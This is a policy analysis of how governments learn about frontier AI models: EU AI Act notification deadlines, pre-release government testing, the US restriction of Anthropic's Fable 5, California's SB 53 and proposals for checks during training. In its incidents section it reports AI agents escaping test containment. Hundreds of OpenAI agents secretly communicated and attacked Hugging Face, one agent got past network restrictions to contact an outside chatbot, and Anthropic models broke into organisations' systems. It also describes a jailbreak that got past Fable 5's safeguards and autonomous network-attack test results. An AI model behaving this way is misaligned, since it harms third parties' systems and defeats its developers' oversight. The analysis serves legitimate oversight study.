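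A developer could still argue that the duty cannot begin before the large pre-training run does. Article 52 opens with the case of a model that "meets the condition", and the Commission itself dates the beginning of a model's life to the start of that run, so a planned model would not yet count as a model. "Becomes known" would then apply to knowledge gained during training, and the notice in the example would be due on 15 March. Recital 112 fits the Commission's view better because it relies on the advance allocation of computing, but it refers to knowledge "before the training is completed", not before training begins. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

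It is also hard to say when a company knows that a training run will pass the threshold. A developer with 500,000 chips knows this as soon as it decides on a serious run. But it may not know the run's final size until its small experiments are done, and the Commission wants that figure to two significant digits. One company might date its knowledge from when it reserved the chips, and another from when it gave the design final approval, perhaps months later. The Commission can ask for the internal records that contain these dates, but outsiders cannot see them.

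The EU rule closes one gap in the US proposal. The company in the earlier example, which decided on a run on 20 April and started it on 10 May, could have waited until July to tell BIS. Under the Commission's reading of Article 52, it would have to notify the Commission by 4 May, six days before the start.

For a smaller developer, the wording can matter even if the plan is settled late. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example needs about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. If the run ends just above that threshold and two weeks of post-training follow, internal use can begin on day 43. The notice is due that same day if the two weeks for notification begin when the run crosses the threshold. If they begin with an estimate on the first day, the notice is due on day 14, which is 29 days before internal use can begin.

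### What happens while training continues

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission but not to get its permission, so training can start or continue before the Commission replies. Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Commission considers these duties to apply throughout the model's life, including pre-training.

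Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes two main documents, a framework and a model report. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits risks across its models. The model report applies those methods to a particular model and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable.

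The developer must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

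In the example, if the developer gives notice on 15 March, the AI Office receives the framework by 19 April, nine days before pre-training ends. If it gives notice on 15 January, the office receives the framework by 19 February, before the run starts. In both cases the model report is due on 23 June, six weeks after employees start using the model. If the developer takes the full extension, the complete report arrives on 14 July.

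Early notice therefore brings forward the general account of a company's methods, but not the assessment of the new model. The gain is even smaller for an established developer, because it will already have filed a framework for earlier models. The framework could help officials prepare in one way, because it must include the developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

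The Code also commits signatories to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable, so a company could decide to stop its own training run. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to request information, examine a model and demand measures to reduce risk. The Commission can also fine a developer, or have it restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. The document lists no express power to halt a training run, although a demand for safeguards might slow one.

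The AI Office can learn more than these minimum reports contain. It encourages informal cooperation during training, and developers that reject the Code may receive more requests for information and model access. How much it learns depends largely on the companies. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

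### Models kept inside a company or outside Europe

The duty applies to the "provider" of a model, which in the Act means a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The developer's location makes no difference, so an American company that sells to Europeans has to notify even if it trains the model in the United States.

| Situation | Does the developer have to notify? |
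|---|---|
| Staff use the model first, and an EU release is planned | Yes, on the normal timetable |
| The model stays in the company but is essential to a service sold in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Staff use the model only for their own research and engineering | Disputed |
| The developer sells the model abroad and clearly excludes use in the EU | No, but a company that builds it into a product for the EU becomes its provider |
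| The developer sells it abroad without such an exclusion, and a customer's product brings it into the EU | Yes |

Whether the duty covers models used only inside a company is disputed. This case may matter most, because a company can use a powerful model to speed up its own research. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a company that never offers the model to others does not obviously fit the definition of a provider.

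The opposing argument comes from recital 97. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers published before the Code was final, the recital exempts purely internal use only if the model does not present systemic risk. A model above 10^25 operations would normally fail that condition. But the passage concerns models that a company builds into its own system and then makes available or puts into service, and it is unclear whether a research assistant for the company's engineers qualifies.

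Apollo Research considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers a company's internal use of a model. It finds at least four readings of the Act that could support this, and notes that a California law, Senate Bill 53, explicitly mentions internal deployment. The case for coverage looks weakest for a model that an American company uses only in the United States and only for research, because the Act applies to foreign developers mainly through the EU market.

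A company might also train a model for its own use, work with it for four months and then decide to sell it in Europe. Presumably it would then have to notify the Commission without delay, since it would already know how much compute the training had used, but the Commission would not hear about the model until after it was finished.

A company could keep a parent model of 10^27 operations for itself and sell a smaller one trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Under one passage of the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train the parent does not count towards the smaller model, which might therefore stay below the threshold. In another passage, the Commission treats a developer's later work on a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation in explaining why. The guidelines do not reconcile the two passages. If the first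 applies, the Commission might receive no notice of either model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers with a large model planned or in training on 2 August 2025 were supposed to notify the Commission by 16 August, but the Commission could not punish late notices for the first year. Its powers to demand documents and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

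The Commission used its new powers within the month, when the AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives "more than 30" as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many companies received questions about safety.

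The requests followed incidents in July in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names both companies. None of these accounts mentions the Commission asking about missing or late notices under Article 52. As of 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48 stressed that the requests did not in themselves establish a breach.

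Very little about the notices is public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By mid-October 2026, no official list or count of notified models was publicly known, nor was any case of a late notice. The list could be long. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the following months.

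Outsiders can check compliance more easily when the documents are public, as with the training-data summaries that developers must publish. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the summaries its researchers could find and estimated how many were missing. Nobody outside the Commission can do the same for notifications. Outside estimates of training compute are also often too rough to show whether a developer should have notified the Commission of a given model.

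The July incidents involved models that the companies were still evaluating, so they would have been a good test of the notification system. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. But it declined to comment when reporters asked in September about particular model versions and their availability in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It is not public whether the Commission had received notices for the models involved, or how long before the incidents. Even a complete list under Article 52 might not answer such questions, because the Act does not require the list to show when each developer notified the Commission or when training began.

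## The case for testing finished models before release

Under Article 52, a developer can announce a new model to the European Commission with an estimated number of operations and a page on method. Supporters of testing doubt that officials can do much with that information. They argue that officials can find out what a model can do only once it exists, and that testing can identify a danger someone can act on. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill to make government tests mandatory, said in November 2026 that it was important to be "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

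Some developers accept part of this argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Before release, most of those facts have to come from testing the model.

Tests of finished models can give very specific results. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its new model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. Under the conditions OpenAI tested, the model did not combine them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. No one could have determined from an estimate of training compute whether the model would reach that level.

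### How a government test works

Officials can learn different things from a test depending on which version of the model the developer gives them and which safeguards are switched on. They need a version that will not refuse requests if they want to find out what the model is able to do. To find out whether the public could misuse it, they try to get around the safeguards on the version the public will get.

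Anthropic's June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests and answers.

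In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

Official and company statements are vague about how long governments have had with each model.

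| Model or commitment | Who gets access | Stated length of access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI | None given |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, UK AISI and private testers | "Weeks" before launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | US government | None given; OpenAI "previewed" its plans and the models' capabilities |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | US government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
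| Anthropic's pledge of 30 June 2026 | US government | "Expanded early access", with no number of days |

It is hard to tell from this whether the testers had enough time. "Weeks" could mean two or eight, and Anthropic's thousands of hours are a total for all testers, with no separate figure for the government. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether officials used GPT-5.6 themselves or only heard about it.

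The time available matters more when the testing team is small. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. In November CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had only an acting director. Anthropic has promised to lend technical staff and computing capacity for government tests. That should help, but it also makes the testers more dependent on the company whose model they are judging.

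Public access to test results varies by country. UK AISI has published detailed scores for some models. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, and De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told it to stop days after the June order. The public therefore learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but readers are relying on the developer's summary of a test of its own product.

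Developers can also decline to submit models for testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports on 25 September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A government that relies on voluntary testing can therefore be unable to test a model when it is new.

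### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too dangerous for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test but does not specify which safeguards, if any, Anthropic had removed.

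The simpler tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, but an attack on a real company involves dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

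Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

UK AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. The simulation had no human defenders, lacked defensive software that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute said it could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

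In other ways, the test may have understated the model's ability. Its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who let it use more might do better. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

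Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% confidence interval). A single success proves that the model can complete the attack, but the uncertainty matters to an official who wants to know how often attacks would work, or whether one version of a model is more dangerous than another.

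That second problem came up within weeks. In mid-May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but the "Cooling Tower" result is harder to dismiss because no model had completed that test before. A government relying on the April result would have had an outdated picture of the model about five weeks after its announcement.

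Even so, officials could act on the April result. The test found that the model could defeat weak defences, so UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep full logs. It also directed them to a government scheme that helps with these basics.

Tests of existing models can also give some warning of future ones, without any notice of a training run. UK AISI has tracked AI cyber skills since 2023. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, it estimated in November 2025 that these skills were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The forecasts went out of date twice in about six months, each time because the next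 model was stronger than predicted.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made testing before release more formal in the United States. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things.

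The first was a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director uses it to decide which are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development will be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
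- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order covers models based on what they can do, whereas the 2023 order and the EU's AI Act rely mainly on how much computing went into them. The advantage is that a small but dangerous model could be covered. But the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered unless the unpublished framework goes further than the order.

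The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. This gives the government more time before the public gets the model, but it may not fit a developer's schedule. In the 58-day example, 42 days pass between the end of post-training and public release. If trusted partners received the model two weeks before the public, only 28 days would be left for the government. A full 30-day review would have to start two days before the model was finished, or the developer would have to delay the release. The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could offer much less.

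Developers can ask about models still under development, so officials might hear of a new model before it is ready to test. But the order does not require developers to ask or set a deadline for asking.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because agencies can still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

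The 60 days ended on 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for most of the models worth testing.

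The White House has been more open about a separate one-page accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations of their models (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord relies on the companies and auditors they hire, so it does not replace the government access under the order.

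### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and almost eight weeks before the framework was due. On 12 June, it received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

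The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. CAISI's assessments would help, but it no longer publishes them.

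The Commerce Department acted on a new legal basis, using an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says the letter cited the department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The letter also relied on a rule that lets BIS, the agency behind the 2024 reporting proposal, require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

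Mayer Brown's lawyers say these grounds have never before been used against every foreign person in the world. They also point out that BIS did not treat remote access to software as an export in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. By then Anthropic was working with the government on a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

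### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the models only to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that group. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the government had approved the partners. OpenAI's wording is weaker and could mean only that it gave the government their names. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service.

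OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to it as a "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. The company described the limited release as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process under the June order. De Mooy puts the length of the limited release at two weeks.

OpenAI's release was voluntary in that no law required it. But the company decided two weeks after the government had shut off a competitor's models, so it had good reason to think that refusing could harm it. For the same reason, a second law-firm article on Mondaq questions how voluntary the new reviews are.

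### Whether earlier notice would have changed either case

Reporting Fable 5's training run months in advance would probably have made little difference. The US government already knew about the model and had tested its safeguards in the weeks before launch. The restriction resulted from a technique that officials learned of within three days of release.

An early notice could not have described that technique, because it worked against safeguards that Anthropic was still developing in the month before release, long after the size of the training run was settled. During that month, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

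What both sides lacked was a shared way to judge the finding. Anthropic said that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act, and proposed scoring each one on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could find it.

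If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first point of this scale. Anthropic has an interest in a standard that excuses most jailbreaks, but even under a stricter one, it would have known in advance what would lead to a ban.

Earlier notice might have given officials time to write such a standard, but they had other warnings that a model like this was coming. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5, and by its own account had worked with the government since about 21 April on the approach behind the June order. Officials spent that time designing a process but had not finished when the model came out. A few extra months might have let them finish, if they had started sooner.

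The lack of preparation did its clearest harm to American users, who lost access even though the directive did not target them. If the government had warned Anthropic that it might restrict access by nationality, the company could have built a way to check users' nationality. Advance notification would not have provided that warning by itself, because it goes from the developer to the government, but it could have started a discussion between them.

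The case for earlier notice is stronger with GPT-5.6 Sol. The government seems to have wanted more time with the model, or more control over its first users, than OpenAI's schedule allowed. If officials had known the expected finishing date two or three months ahead, they could have booked testers and agreed on the trusted partners before the model was ready. Part of the two-week limited release might then have taken place before the launch date. OpenAI could have told officials its schedule without reporting the size of the run. But the government may also have wanted to watch real users before a wider release, in which case earlier notice would not have shortened the wait.

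### Late tests and unpublished criteria

Critics object that tests come too late and leave too much to officials' discretion. They are partly right about timing, because tests shortly before release do little about earlier theft or misuse inside the company. Supporters can reply that these tests still come in time to protect the public, and that developers could give testers access sooner, while the model is still in training.

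De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, makes the fullest argument about the government's discretion. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is "reasonable in principle", but objects that the US process had no published criteria or defined timelines and that the government relied mainly on pressure. A developer cannot tell in advance whether the NSA will designate its model. The rules also don't specify when the 30 days begin, what could extend them or what happens when they run out. Roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, but nobody outside knew how the government chose them.

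Supporters of testing can answer that earlier signals would make officials rely even more on guesswork. A government that restricted a model because its training run was large would have no evidence of a particular danger, and the developer would have nothing specific to dispute. With Fable 5, the government's worry concerned something the model had done, so Anthropic could at least examine the Amazon report, rerun the prompts on other models and change its classifier.

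The reply is a strong argument about evidence, but it does not address the complaint about rules. A developer can read a compute threshold in the law and work out before training whether it applies, even if compute is a crude measure of danger. The NSA's classified benchmark may measure danger much better but still leave the developer unable to plan.

De Mooy proposes publishing part of the criteria and keeping the test methods secret. Export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on encryption key length, for example. The government would state which abilities trigger a review and set a deadline for finishing it. If the review wasn't finished by then, the developer could release the model. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name the law they were using and explain why. De Mooy would also keep a public compute or capability threshold as a first screen, so that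 developers knew whether to expect a review.

Officials could adopt all of this without testing any earlier. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview gives the number of steps, attempts and tokens, and describes what the simulation lacked. This suggests that a government can also publish a good deal about a dangerous ability without giving attackers instructions.

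## The case for checks during training and internal use

A notice sent before training describes a model that does not exist yet, and by the time a model is tested shortly before release, the developer's staff may already have used it for weeks. Some researchers, campaigners and AI executives therefore want a government or an independent body to see the developer's risk assessment before a large training run, check the model as it trains, and examine it again before employees start using it.

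On 16 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate for more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally", in a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

The case for checks during training and internal use rests partly on the fact that outsiders can see very little, since satellite images do not show what a data centre's chips are doing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. If training is similarly hidden, outsiders need either access to the company or a reason to trust its reports to know what happens during a run.

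### The incidents of 2026

The main evidence for earlier checks is that several models escaped their developers' control while still in testing or training. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly 700 of them joined the attack.

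Accounts differ on whether the attack happened during training or testing. The New Indian Express places it in a training run, while La Tercera places it in a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated the attack, also describes a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have told a government about its role until a week after the attack ended.

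Another incident clearly happened during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions in a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and had made the incident public by 25 September.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's report lists Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic's share prospectus later gave the number of models as four, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article.

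OpenAI's June incident was a breach of an Australian government health portal. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office, and it did not report an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the scope of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on a disputed definition.

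The table below shows whether a training notice or an outside test would have come before each incident, assuming that every model was large enough to require a notice at the start of training and that outside testers receive a model about two weeks after post-training ends, as in the earlier example.

| Incident | Stage | First public disclosure | Would a training notice have come first? | Would an outside test have come first? |
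|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: access to three organisations' systems, from April | Company's own tests | 30 July | Yes | Not for the internal model; unclear for the others |
| OpenAI: breach of an Australian health portal, June | Unclear | Later in 2026 | Yes | Only if the model was finished and close to release, or already public |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Company's own tests | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
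| OpenAI: contact with an outside chatbot, 20 September | Training run | By 25 September | Yes | No |

Public disclosure dates only roughly indicate when officials heard, since a company can tell a government earlier in private. OpenAI's silence about the Australian breach shows how hard it is to check when officials were told.

A training notice would have come first in every case, perhaps months earlier, but officials would have learned little of use from it. It would have included the size of the run, but not whether the developer's test systems were properly sealed off from the internet. An outside test could have identified a model's tendency to attack other systems, but probably too late for the July and September incidents. Someone inside the company could have inspected the test systems before the agents started work.

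Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all had such cases since July, none with significant consequences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable group of agents could take control of much of the internet within six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. The incidents so far support only the weaker claim that an unreleased model can damage other people's systems.

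Most of these accidents seem to have happened during tests, so running more tests earlier would create more chances for accidents. An outside evaluator who only adds another round of cyber tests could make matters worse. Checking first whether the company can contain the model would be more useful.

Evaluators who follow a model for months are more likely to notice rare behaviour than those who have it for a couple of weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in late July, spread over 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. If about 8% of runs go wrong, a tester with time for only ten runs has a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual, though the real figure will vary with the model and the task.

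### California's Senate Bill 53

California already requires some reporting on models that companies use internally. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it applies to a developer before its first model of that size is finished. Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million have extra duties.

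California's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists these risks as attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crimes such as cyberattacks, and loss of control. *SB 53* also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

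This gives officials regular information about internal use, which neither the US proposal of 2024 nor the EU's notices reliably provide. But the summaries can arrive late. In the example where a 58-day run starts on 1 March 2027, employees begin using the model on 12 May and the public gets it on 23 June. A company that files on 1 April and 1 July might not mention the risks of using the model internally until eight days after its public release.

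The law does not require a developer to announce a training run, and the words "any assessment" mean that what the state learns depends on how thoroughly the company examines itself. A company that does little testing may send almost nothing.

Lawmakers also weakened the bill before it passed. An analysis from the California Assembly lists the changes, which include:

- moving assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries;
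- narrowing some kinds of reportable safety incident to those that actually cause harm;
- cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The second change could matter for incidents like those of 2026. If an agent breaks into another company's system but nobody is hurt, the developer may be able to argue that it has nothing to report.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a review of the law in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. They think the law can produce evidence for later policy, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

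A year after California's law passed, their review still treats as open questions which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state also needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that build their successors. This suggests that the "trust" half of the arrangement is further along than the "verify" half.

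The reviewers know the field well, but some have ties to it. Cuéllar, who proposed a national registry in 2023, worked on the review and has since joined Anthropic. Another of the review's writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' summaries.

Companies can also treat the law as paperwork. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. A company might have good legal reasons to keep its binding promises narrow, but a regulator who reads only the legal version could misunderstand how the company works.

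### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's delayed run

The most prominent proposal for earlier checks comes from Amodei, who heads a company that the checks would bind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace of progress. An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee.

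Under the plan, as summarised by Common Dreams (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would then examine models and could block unsafe ones. Amodei also wants the law to stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

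Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. He thinks today's models cannot do this without people but may be able to soon. He would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days but exempts safety work.

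In the running example, post-training ends on 12 May, so the developer could not use the model for research on its successors until some time between 11 July and 10 August. The public would have had the model since 23 June, so unless the law also covered customers, a rival could use it for AI research before the developer could.

To enforce the wait, an agency would need to know when each developer finished a model and what its researchers did with it afterwards. A notice before training would provide neither fact, and a test before release would not show how researchers had used the model. The agency would therefore need evaluators inside the company or regular access to its records.

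Anthropic has also postponed the start of pre-training for its own next run by at least six weeks, from November to January. By announcing the delay, it told the public about the run before it began. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). "This delay was not due to any safety or security incidents," he wrote, according to The National. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

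Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It adds that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The author still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal plans could in principle check the dates, which is a modest argument for Amodei's proposal.

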